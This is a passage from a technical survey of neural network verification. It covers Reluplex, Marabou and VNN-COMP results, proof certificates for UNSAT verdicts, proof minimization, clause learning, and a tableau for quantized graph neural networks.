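| 2 | Pivot₂ $a_3$ with $f_1$, Update $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Update_b on $(b_1, f_1)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Pivot₂ $a_1$ with $x$, Update $a_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | Pivot₂ $a_2$ with $b_2$, Update $a_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
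| 6 | ReluSuccess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pivot rewrites the rows without changing any values, so the table combines each pivot with the update after it.

1. At the start only $y$ is out of bounds. It is non-basic, so Update can raise it to 0.5, but this also raises $a_3$ to 0.5.
2. To lower $a_3$, one can raise $f_1$ or $f_2$. Pivoting with $f_1$ gives the row $f_1 = -f_2 + y - a_3$, and returning $a_3$ to 0 raises $f_1$ to 0.5.
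3. All variables are now within bounds, but the first pair is broken because $b_1 = 0$ and $f_1 = 0.5$. Update_b raises $b_1$, which pushes $a_1$ out of bounds.
4. The pivot gives the rows $x = b_1 - a_1$ and $a_2 = b_1 + b_2 - a_1$. Returning $a_1$ to 0 therefore raises both $x$ and $a_2$ to 0.5.
5. The last pivot gives $b_2 = -b_1 + a_1 + a_2$, and returning $a_2$ to 0 lowers $b_2$ to −0.5. The second pair still holds because $\max(0, -0.5) = 0$.

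The derivation ends with the witness $x = 0.5$, and running the network on it gives $y = 0.5$. If the property was "$y < 0.5$ for every $x$ in $[0, 1]$", the witness is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without splitting either ReLU.

### Tighter bounds and later splits

Step 2 involved some luck. If Reluplex pivots $a_3$ with $f_2$, $f_2$ becomes 0.5 and the second pair breaks. Update_b raises $b_2$ to 0.5, which also raises $a_2$ to 0.5. Because $x$ is already at its lower bound, Reluplex can lower $a_2$ only by moving $b_2$ back to 0, which breaks the pair again. The pair cannot be repaired while $f_2 = 0.5$, because that would require $x = -0.5$.

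Tightening the bounds solves the problem at once. The bounds of the non-basic variables in a row imply bounds for its basic variable, whatever the current assignment is. For lower bounds, the rule is

$$l(x_i) := \sum_{T_{ij} > 0} T_{ij}\, l(x_j) + \sum_{T_{ij} < 0} T_{ij}\, u(x_j)$$

whenever the right-hand side is larger than the old bound. The rule for upper bounds exchanges $l$ and $u$ and applies when the result is smaller. In the row $b_2 = -x + a_2$, $x \ge 0$ and $a_2 = 0$ imply $b_2 \le 0$. The second ReLU is therefore inactive and $f_2 = 0$, so only $f_1$ can supply the 0.5 that $y$ needs.

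Bounds also reduce the number of splits in a proof. Suppose we widen the input range to $[-1, 1]$ and ask whether $y$ can lie in $[1.5, 2]$. Each ReLU alone can output up to 1, so the bounds only give $y \le 2$ and do not rule this out. We therefore split the first ReLU:

- On the active branch, $x \ge 0$ and $f_1 = x$. Then $b_2 = -x \le 0$, so the second ReLU is inactive and $y = x \le 1$. This contradicts $y \ge 1.5$.
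- On the inactive branch, $x \le 0$ and $f_1 = 0$. Then $b_2 = -x \ge 0$, so the second ReLU is active and $y = -x \le 1$, with the same contradiction.

Both branches close, which proves that $y < 1.5$ for every $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. One split was enough for two ReLUs. In experiments, Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds fixed all the others.

The Reluplex implementation corrects out-of-bounds variables first and broken pairs afterwards. It splits a ReLU only after five repairs or repair pivots on its pair, a threshold chosen by experiment. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the implementation closes the branch and looks for the split that caused the conflict. For example, if the search is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the conflict, it undoes the eighth, seventh and sixth without trying their other sides, which would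 fail for the same reason.

Reluplex handles only conjunctions of constraints. It runs inside a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, where a Boolean search engine chooses between the cases of any disjunction and passes the resulting conjunctions to Reluplex. Reluplex can also pass its own case splits to this engine, which then manages the whole proof tableau.

### Soundness and completeness

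Katz and colleagues call their calculus sound because both verdicts are correct. A SAT leaf is correct because pivots preserve the solutions of the rows and updates keep the assignment a solution. Bounds only get tighter along a branch, so an assignment that satisfies the bounds at the leaf also satisfies the original bounds, and ReluSuccess checks the ReLU pairs.

To prove that an UNSAT answer is correct, it is enough to show that if the original constraints have a solution $s$, then at least one branch always keeps $s$ within its bounds and cannot close.

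- Pivots and updates do not change any bounds.
- Tightened bounds follow from the rows and the old bounds, so $s$ satisfies them too.
- At a split, $s$ has either $b \ge 0$ or $b \le 0$ and so stays on at least one side.
- Failure cannot close the branch that contains $s$. If a basic $x_i$ is below its lower bound, its value in $s$ is higher. Some non-basic variable in its row must then have a different value in $s$, in the direction that raises $x_i$. That value is within bounds, so the variable has room to move and $\mathit{slack}^+(x_i)$ is not empty. The other case is symmetric.

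So if all leaves are UNSAT, no solution exists. This argument assumes exact arithmetic.

Completeness means that, from any starting point, some derivation reaches a verdict. One such derivation splits every ReLU first. Each leaf is then a linear problem, which simplex solves in finitely many steps if it chooses pivots by Bland's rule (the eligible variable with the lowest index). This derivation may be far too long to carry out, but its existence proves completeness. The lazy strategy also terminates, because it allows only a fixed number of repairs per pair before a split, and the network has finitely many ReLUs.

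### Why the problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete when the input and output constraints are linear. Katz and colleagues give a proof, but the arguments for membership in NP and for NP-hardness both need a small repair.

The Reluplex paper shows that the problem is in NP by using the counterexample itself as the certificate, since one can check it by running the network. But a counterexample is a vector of real numbers, and the paper doesn't show that one with a short description always exists. The certificate can instead be a list that marks each ReLU as active or inactive. Given the list, the remaining constraints form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

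To show NP-hardness, they reduce from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as $p \vee q \vee \neg r$. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes $\neg r$ as $1 - r$. For a clause with literals $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, it computes

$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big),$$

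which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if none is. With $n$ clauses, the output condition requires the values $c$ to add up to $n$, so every clause must be true.

Linear constraints can restrict an input to $[0, 1]$ but not to the two values 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues therefore add a further ReLU expression for each input,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1 + \varepsilon),$$

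and require it to lie in $[0, \varepsilon]$ for a very small $\varepsilon$. They state that this forces $x$ to be within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. It doesn't, because at $x = \tfrac12$ both terms are 0, which the range allows. If every input is $\tfrac12$, every literal is $\tfrac12$ as well, the literals of each clause add up to $\tfrac32$, and every $c$ is 1. The network would then meet the output condition even for an unsatisfiable formula.

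The requirement $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) = 0$ works instead. Its left side equals $x$ up to $\tfrac12$ and $1 - x$ above that, so within $[0, 1]$ it is 0 only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The theorem therefore still holds. Later work usually cites a second paper for it too. For example, Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, credits both Katz and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange.

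Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network. Proving that a property holds is correspondingly coNP-complete.

### The aircraft-collision experiments of 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Its developers had explored replacing the table with 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 MB. Each network handles one of five previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost.

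Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right", and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Earlier complete methods had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

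The first experiment compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about whether one output could reach a given constant. All eight queries had solutions. Each solver had four hours per query. Reluplex solved all of them in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Its logs showed that it timed out whenever a query required case splits. Of the four SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two queries each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none.

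The main experiment used ten properties that the networks should have. The times below are totals over all networks on which Reluplex finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
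| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proof | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
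| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proof | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof | 5.5 |

The researchers decided that the behaviour that violated property 2 was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to remove it.

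The proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits in total. The deepest nesting of splits averaged 47 over those networks, far below the 300 splits per branch needed to decide every ReLU.

Reluplex also tested local robustness, which here means changing each input by at most $\delta$ leaves the advisory unchanged. At one of five test points, it found a counterexample for $\delta = 0.05$ in 24 seconds and proved robustness for $\delta = 0.025$ in 609 seconds. At another, it proved robustness for $\delta = 0.01$ in 6 seconds but took about four hours for $\delta = 0.1$. A global version, which compares two copies of the network on all pairs of nearby inputs, worked only for small networks.

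The Reluplex implementation used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been too slow for the millions of pivots involved. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5000 pivots and recomputed the tableau from the original rows if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these measures do not guarantee soundness. The implementation also produced no certificate that another program could use to check an UNSAT verdict.

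### Marabou and current verifiers

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. In his July 2026 tutorial, Isac describes a query as a system $A \cdot V = 0$ with bounds on the variables $V$ and activation constraints on some of them. Marabou first searches for an assignment that satisfies the linear part. If none exists, the branch closes. If Marabou finds one that also satisfies the activation constraints, it is a counterexample. If the assignment violates those constraints, Marabou may split the query and repeat the process on each part.

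Marabou still delays its splits, but it derives tighter bounds. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of neurons in earlier layers, which can fix ReLUs or close a branch early. These bounds are approximate, so they cannot settle every query without splitting. Marabou also supports other piecewise-linear activation functions, can divide a query among several workers, and can produce proofs of UNSAT verdicts, though not while dividing a query. Researchers have applied it to robot navigation, network congestion control and wildfire detection.

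The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on shared benchmarks, but its recent results do not compare Marabou's speed with that of other verifiers. Marabou is not among the participants listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) or the 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

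α,β-CROWN won in 2026 with 2344 of a possible 2400 points in the main track. It computes linear bounds for many branches at once on a graphics processor and splits where the bounds are too loose. This is still a branching proof search in which each branch restricts the network's non-linear parts, but it uses bound propagation for most of what Reluplex did with simplex. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, is closer to Reluplex in design because it combines a Boolean search engine with a specialised solver for the network.

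The ACAS Xu benchmark is now easy. It has 186 instances of the ten properties from 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, solved all of them, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. All three tools ran on machines with graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement. A deliberately simple entrant called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, solved 92 of the 186.

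No tool yet solves every query on harder networks. One benchmark has 60 robustness queries on six image classifiers, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1000 seconds when they were selected. The best tool in the competition solved 38 of the 60.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. To expose such errors, one benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with known answers as ReLU networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. For most other instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for UNSAT verdicts as a longer-term goal.

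## Proof trees when no counterexample exists

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the user has no input to test and must trust a program that may have performed millions of floating-point operations. A verifier can reduce this reliance by recording why each branch of its search closed, in a form that a much simpler program can check.

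Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou to produce a proof when no counterexample exists (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could do this. The proof is a tree that mirrors the search. Each inner node records a split on one ReLU, and each leaf holds a list of numbers proving that the linear constraints there contradict each other.

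We cannot expect such proofs always to be short. Deciding whether a property holds is coNP-complete, so if every property that holds had a polynomial-size proof, NP would equal coNP, which is a major open question. The certificate at each leaf is small, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### A contradiction as a weighted sum

The linear constraints at a leaf are equations of the form "expression = 0" and a lower and upper bound for each variable. To refute them, one multiplies each equation by some number and adds the results. Any solution would make the sum 0, so if the bounds force the sum to be negative, there is no solution.

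Let $A$ be the matrix of coefficients, $V$ the vector of variables and $w$ the vector of multipliers, and write the weighted sum $w^{\mathsf T} A V$ as $\sum_j c_j x_j$. The vector $w$ proves the contradiction if

$$\sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, u(x_j) + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, l(x_j) < 0.$$

The left side is the largest value the sum can take within the bounds. By Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. The vector $w$ is therefore called a Farkas certificate.

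### The tree for a network with two ReLUs

We can build a complete proof for the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from the Reluplex example. The input $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$, and the question is whether $y \ge 1.5$ is possible. As before, $b_i$ is the input of the $i$-th ReLU and $f_i$ is its output.

We also add a variable $d_i = f_i - b_i$ for each ReLU, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) do in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. This difference is never negative, and it is 0 when the ReLU is active. A split then changes only bounds: the active side gets $b_i \ge 0$ and $d_i \le 0$, and the inactive side gets $b_i \le 0$ and $f_i \le 0$. The equations are the same at every node:

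$$
\begin{aligned}
E_1:&\quad x - b_1 = 0 & \qquad E_4:&\quad f_1 - b_1 - d_1 = 0\\
E_2:&\quad x + b_2 = 0 & \qquad E_5:&\quad f_2 - b_2 - d_2 = 0\\
E_3:&\quad f_1 + f_2 - y = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Before any split, these linear constraints have a solution with $x = 0$ and $f_1 = d_1 = y = 1.5$, although it violates the first ReLU. Splitting only the first ReLU is not enough, because $f_2$ can still be 1.5. The tree therefore splits both ReLUs and has four leaves.

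| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Multipliers for $E_1, \dots, E_5$ | Weighted sum | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | $f_1 + f_2 - y$ | $0 + 0 - 1.5 = -1.5$ |
| inactive | active | 0, −1, 1, 0, −1 | $f_1 - x + d_2 - y$ | $0 - 0 + 0 - 1.5 = -1.5$ |
| active | inactive | 1, 0, 1, −1, 0 | $x + d_1 + f_2 - y$ | $1 + 0 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$ |
| active | active | 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 | $d_1 + d_2 - y$ | $0 + 0 - 1.5 = -1.5$ |

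All four values are negative, so no input in $[0, 1]$ gives $y \ge 1.5$. The active–inactive leaf comes closest to failing, where the network computes $y = x$, which can reach 1.

The verifier does not have to search for these multipliers afterwards. Whenever it tightens a bound, it updates a vector that records how the bound follows from the equations. At the active–inactive leaf, it could proceed as follows:

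1. $E_1$ gives $b_1 = x \le 1$, with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
2. Subtracting $E_4$ gives $f_1 = b_1 + d_1 \le 1$, with the vector (1, 0, 0, −1, 0).
3. Adding $E_3$ gives $y = f_1 + f_2 \le 1$, with the vector (1, 0, 1, −1, 0).

The last bound contradicts $y \ge 1.5$, and its vector is the certificate in the table. The verifier stores only two vectors per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the current upper bound, no matter how often it tightens the bounds.

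The checker walks through the tree from the root and confirms that the root matches the original query, that each split covers both phases of one of the network's ReLUs, and that each weighted sum is negative. It never has to pivot, divide or choose a split.

### Bounds that depend on a ReLU

A verifier that tightens bounds through the ReLUs can prove the same claim without splitting. As in the Reluplex example, $b_2 = -x \le 0$ makes the second ReLU inactive, so $f_2 \le 0$, and $b_1 \le 1$ implies $f_1 \le 1$. Now $E_3$ alone is enough, because $f_1 + f_2 - y$ is at most $1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$.

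The equations allow $f_2$ to be positive as long as $d_2$ is too, so no weighted sum of them justifies the step from $b_2 \le 0$ to $f_2 \le 0$. The proof records such a step as a lemma, which contains a Farkas vector for the old bound ($b_2 \le 0$), the name of a rule about ReLUs, and the new bound ($f_2 \le 0$). The checker verifies the vector and confirms that the rule is on a list of permitted rules. It can then use the new bound at that node and everywhere below it.

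Rules can also derive bounds on a ReLU's input from bounds on its output. For example, $f \le 5$ implies $b \le 5$, because a ReLU's input $b$ never exceeds its output $f$.

### How rounding can hide a counterexample

Suppose we ask for $y \ge 1$ instead. Now $x = 1$ is a counterexample, since the network outputs exactly 1 there. At the active–inactive leaf, the largest value of the weighted sum is $1 + 0 + 0 - 1 = 0$. This is not negative, so the branch must stay open.

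But if rounding errors turned the bound $f_1 \le 1$ into $f_1 \le 0.9999999$, the solver would find a contradiction, close the branch, and report that the property holds even though a counterexample exists. A checker that uses the original equations and exact fractions gets 0 and rejects the certificate.

Exact arithmetic is more practical in a checker than in a solver because the checker only computes weighted sums. The solver's multipliers may contain rounding errors, but they still prove the contradiction as long as the exact value of the resulting sum is negative.

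The proof is still about an ideal network that computes with real numbers, as Isac and colleagues note, and not about one that rounds.

### What proofs cost in 2022 and 2025

In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of the 180 queries. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 per proof. The checker rejected 77 leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed in full.

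Marabou's verdict can be right even when its certificate for a leaf is rejected. The researchers passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it confirmed each contradiction in under 20 seconds.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking the proofs was faster than solving, by "a factor of 66.5%" in the paper's wording. The researchers disabled the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% may not include the time lost by running without them. The proofs also did not cover Marabou's preprocessing.

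These proofs contain many lemmas that are not used in any contradiction, because the verifier records each lemma before determining whether the proof needs it. The 2025 work on proof minimization removes them in two steps, starting with dependency analysis. When a leaf closes, the verifier identifies the bounds used in the leaf's weighted sum, finds the lemmas that supplied them, and repeats this for the vectors in those lemmas. It can delete any lemma it never reaches.

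The second step removes lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. In the one-node proof above, the sum is −0.5, so the bounds can be loosened somewhat. If the query had already included the weaker bound $f_2 \le 0.3$, the sum without the lemma $f_2 \le 0$ would be −0.2. That is still negative, so the lemma is unnecessary. The algorithm removes lemmas in increasing order of their contribution to the sum. As printed, it may use up the whole margin, which would leave a sum of 0 and no contradiction, so the comparison at a leaf has to be strict.

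Isac and colleagues tested these methods on six benchmarks. The averages below are from a variant that first tries to remove lemmas with many dependencies. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s | +8.4% |
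| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s | +20.2% |
| Cora (digit images) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1633 s | 365 s | +10.0% |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7.3% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8.1% |

Dependency analysis accounts for most of the reduction. On its own, it cut the ACAS Xu proofs to 59,231 vectors. The original version ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 queries and proved 82 properties. With dependency analysis alone, no query ran out of memory and the number of proofs rose to 107. The variant in the table produced smaller proofs but completed only 96.

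### Exact certificates and independent checkers

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that verifiers export all their certificates as exact fractions. The constraints take the form $Av \le b$, and a certificate is a vector of multipliers $y \ge 0$ with

$$y^{\mathsf T} A = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad y^{\mathsf T} b < 0.$$

Here all variables must cancel exactly and leave a false inequality between numbers. At the active–inactive leaf, the constraints reduce to $x \le 1$, $y - x \le 0$ and $-y \le -1.5$, where $y$ is again the network's output. Adding them with multipliers of 1 gives $0 \le -0.5$.

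A similar certificate can justify a new bound. To prove $c^{\mathsf T} v \le \tau$, the multipliers must satisfy $y^{\mathsf T} A = c^{\mathsf T}$ and $y^{\mathsf T} b \le \tau$. Gokavarapu also proves that any contradiction among inequalities in $d$ variables can be derived from at most $d + 1$ of them. The example has two variables and uses three inequalities. In a real query, $d$ may count variables for every neuron, and the theorem does not limit the number of leaves.

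Gokavarapu lists definitions, theorems and small worked examples as contributions, but no measurements. In practice, rounding a solver's multipliers to nearby fractions will usually spoil the exact cancellation.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty in a working verifier. It takes the multipliers that Marabou found for the equations and recomputes the weighted sum in arbitrary precision. It then adds each bound with exactly the multiplier that cancels the remaining variables. It writes the result in Alethe, a standard proof format for SMT solvers, and an independent program, Carcara, checks it, also in arbitrary precision.

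Carcara is much smaller than the verifier, but nobody has formally proved it correct. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for neural network proofs, written in the theorem prover Imandra. That checker does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. The proof-minimization paper lists support for bound-tightening lemmas as future work.

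The parallel version of PICID reported "no counterexample" 598 times on four benchmarks:

| Outcome | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Carcara accepted the whole proof | 527 |
| The proof had holes, but Carcara accepted the rest | 3 |
| Carcara rejected the proof | 2 |
| Checking ran out of time or memory | 12 |
| Preprocessing settled the query, so there was no proof | 54 |

A hole is a step that PICID marks as unproved because its own check of the multipliers failed. In one case, PICID reported that no counterexample existed although Marabou had found one. The proof had holes at the steps where the error could have occurred, so a user who required a complete proof would have rejected the verdict.

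Checking such detailed proofs can take longer than finding them. On ACAS Xu, the parallel version took an average of 618 seconds to prove a property on 16 cores, and Carcara took an average of 1014 seconds to check a proof on one thread. NeuralSAT verified properties much faster and proved 135 of them, to PICID's 110. But its own checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic, confirmed only 58 of its proofs within the limits, while Carcara fully accepted 98 of PICID's.

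### Learning from closed branches

A Farkas certificate also shows which splits caused a contradiction. Suppose the two ReLUs in our example belong to a larger network, and the search has already fixed eight other ReLUs when it reaches the active–inactive leaf. If the weighted sum is still $x + d_1 + f_2 - y$, with the original bounds on $x$ and $y$, the contradiction doesn't depend on the other eight choices. The verifier can then record the clause "ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 2 is active", which rules out the active–inactive case for all 256 combinations of the other eight.

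Solvers for propositional logic have long used this technique, known as conflict-driven clause learning. An earlier neural network verifier, *DeepCDCL* (2024), stores closed paths in a pool, where separate threads analyse them to find clauses. PICID instead derives each clause from the proof it is already producing. It traces the bounds in the weighted sum back through any lemmas until only input constraints and splits remain. The splits form the clause, which therefore comes with its own proof.

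Without parallelism, PICID proved 95 ACAS Xu properties, compared with 82 for Marabou when both wrote proofs in Alethe. Across the four benchmarks, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou when no counterexample existed. When one existed, the ratio ranged from 0.66 to 2.9, so PICID was sometimes slower. Clause learning may not explain the whole difference, because PICID also chooses its splits differently.

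A verifier can also reuse clauses from one query in the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is safe if the network is the same and the new query allows no inputs or undesired outputs that the old one excluded. The clause from our example stays valid if $x$ is restricted to $[0, 0.5]$. It can fail on $[0, 2]$, where $x = 1.5$ gives $y = 1.5$ with the first ReLU active and the second inactive.

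Their method records a clause with all the splits on the path to a closed leaf. In the example with eight other ReLUs, the clause would include all ten splits. A clause this long is of little use within the same search, which will not return to that path, but a later query may reach that path again. Even a query that times out can produce useful clauses.

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and measured two speedups:

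- To find how far one can alter an image of a digit before the network's answer changes, a verifier tries many distances in turn. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35 times. The number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1000.
- In a spacecraft-docking task, the verifier divided the input region whenever a query timed out. Reusing clauses in the smaller regions reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times.

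In a third task, finding small sets of pixels that determine a network's answer, the final sets were only about 0.5% smaller. Since these clauses have no proofs attached, a branch closed by a rounding error in one query could also make later queries miss a counterexample.

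## A tableau for graph neural networks with fixed-width numbers

The proofs in the previous section are about networks that compute with real numbers. A computer uses numbers of fixed width, so its additions and multiplications may round or overflow. At the IJCAI conference in 2025, Sälzer and colleagues presented a tableau that treats rounding and overflow as part of the network. It applies to quantized GNNs, whose features, weights and intermediate results all come from one finite set $\mathbb{K}$ of numbers.

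Because $\mathbb{K}$ is finite, the search can guess the exact value of every quantity in the computation, as the tableau for modal logic guesses a side of each disjunction. The search doesn't need the simplex algorithm and works for any activation function that a program can evaluate in polynomial memory. But the number of possible guesses is enormous for realistic bit widths.

### Expressions, formulas and the verification problem

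The logic has expressions, which have a number as their value at each vertex, and formulas, which are true or false there. The grammar for expressions is

$$\xi ::= c \mid x_i \mid \alpha(\xi) \mid \mathrm{agg}(\xi) \mid \xi + \xi \mid c\,\xi$$

An expression can be a constant $c$ from $\mathbb{K}$ or the vertex's $i$-th feature $x_i$. We can build larger expressions by applying the activation function $\alpha$ to an expression, adding two expressions, or multiplying one by a constant. The value of the expression $\mathrm{agg}(\xi)$ at a vertex is the sum of the values of $\xi$ at that vertex's successors. All these operations follow machine arithmetic, including its rounding and overflow.

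Atomic formulas have the form $\xi \ge k$, and you can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The equation $\xi = k$ is short for $\xi \ge k$ and $-\xi + k \ge 0$.

Aggregation is the only way to refer to other vertices, so it replaces the diamond and the box. For example, $\mathrm{agg}(1) = 4$ means that a vertex has exactly four successors, as long as $\mathbb{K}$ includes 5. If sums saturate at 4, meaning that any larger sum becomes 4, the formula is true at every vertex with four or more successors. Sälzer and colleagues give $\mathrm{agg}(3) = 10$ as an example of an unsatisfiable formula, but if sums saturate at 10, a vertex with four successors satisfies it.

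The linear-constrained validity problem (LVP) is to decide whether a property with linear input and output conditions, like the one in the bot-detection example, is valid for a given GNN. The quantized version also specifies the number of bits $n$ and a possibly infinite bound $\delta$ on the arity.

To turn a GNN into a formula, one replaces each layer's inputs with the expressions for the layer before. Suppose a network has two features per vertex and every layer computes

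$$
\begin{aligned}
\xi_{i+1} &= \alpha\big(\xi_i + 2\xi'_i - 3\,\mathrm{agg}(\xi_i) + 4\,\mathrm{agg}(\xi'_i) + 5\big)\\
\xi'_{i+1} &= \alpha\big(6\xi_i + 7\xi'_i + 8\,\mathrm{agg}(\xi_i) - 9\,\mathrm{agg}(\xi'_i) + 10\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

with the original features as $\xi_0$ and $\xi'_0$. Each line mentions expressions from the previous layer four times. Written out in full, an expression for ten layers would contain $4^{10}$ feature symbols, or more than a million. The shared graph has only two activation nodes per layer, so it needs 20.

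### The rules

As in the tableau for modal logic, a term $(w\ \varphi)$ places $\varphi$ at the vertex $w$. The root's name is the empty word $\varepsilon$, its successors are 1, 2 and so on, and 21 is the first successor of 2. The rules for "and" and "or" are unchanged, negations still move inward, and the other rules deal with numbers.

| Rule | The branch contains | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
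| ≥ | $(w\ \xi \ge k)$ | chooses some $k' \ge k$ and adds $(w\ \xi = k')$ |
| ¬≥ | $(w\ \neg(\xi \ge k))$ | chooses some $k' < k$ and adds $(w\ \xi = k')$ |
| + | $(w\ \xi_1 + \xi_2 = k)$ | chooses $k_1$ and $k_2$ whose machine sum is $k$, and adds $(w\ \xi_1 = k_1)$ and $(w\ \xi_2 = k_2)$ |
| × | $(w\ c\,\xi = k)$ | chooses $k'$ whose machine product with $c$ is $k$, and adds $(w\ \xi = k')$ |
| α | $(w\ \alpha(\xi) = k)$ | chooses $k'$ with $\alpha(k') = k$ and adds $(w\ \xi = k')$ |
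| Arity | a term at $w$, but no arity for $w$ | chooses $\delta' \le \delta$ and adds $(w\ \mathrm{arity} = \delta')$ |
| Agg | $(w\ \mathrm{agg}(\xi) = k)$ and $(w\ \mathrm{arity} = \delta')$ | chooses $k_1, \dots, k_{\delta'}$ whose machine sum is $k$, and adds $(w1\ \xi = k_1), \dots, (w\delta'\ \xi = k_{\delta'})$ |
| Constant clash | $(w\ c = k)$ with $c \ne k$ | closes the branch |
| Feature clash | $(w\ x_i = k)$ and $(w\ x_i = k')$ with $k \ne k'$ | closes the branch |

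For ReLU, the α rule depends on the sign of $k$. A positive $k$ has only itself as a preimage, $k = 0$ has every zero or negative number in $\mathbb{K}$, and a negative $k$ has none. A program can apply the rule without a formula for the inverse of $\alpha$ by guessing $k'$, computing $\alpha(k')$ and comparing the result with $k$. This also works for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid.

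Rounding can leave the × rule with several choices for $k'$ or none. For example, no whole number $k'$ satisfies $3k' = 10$. When the coefficient is smaller than 1, many inputs may round to the same product.

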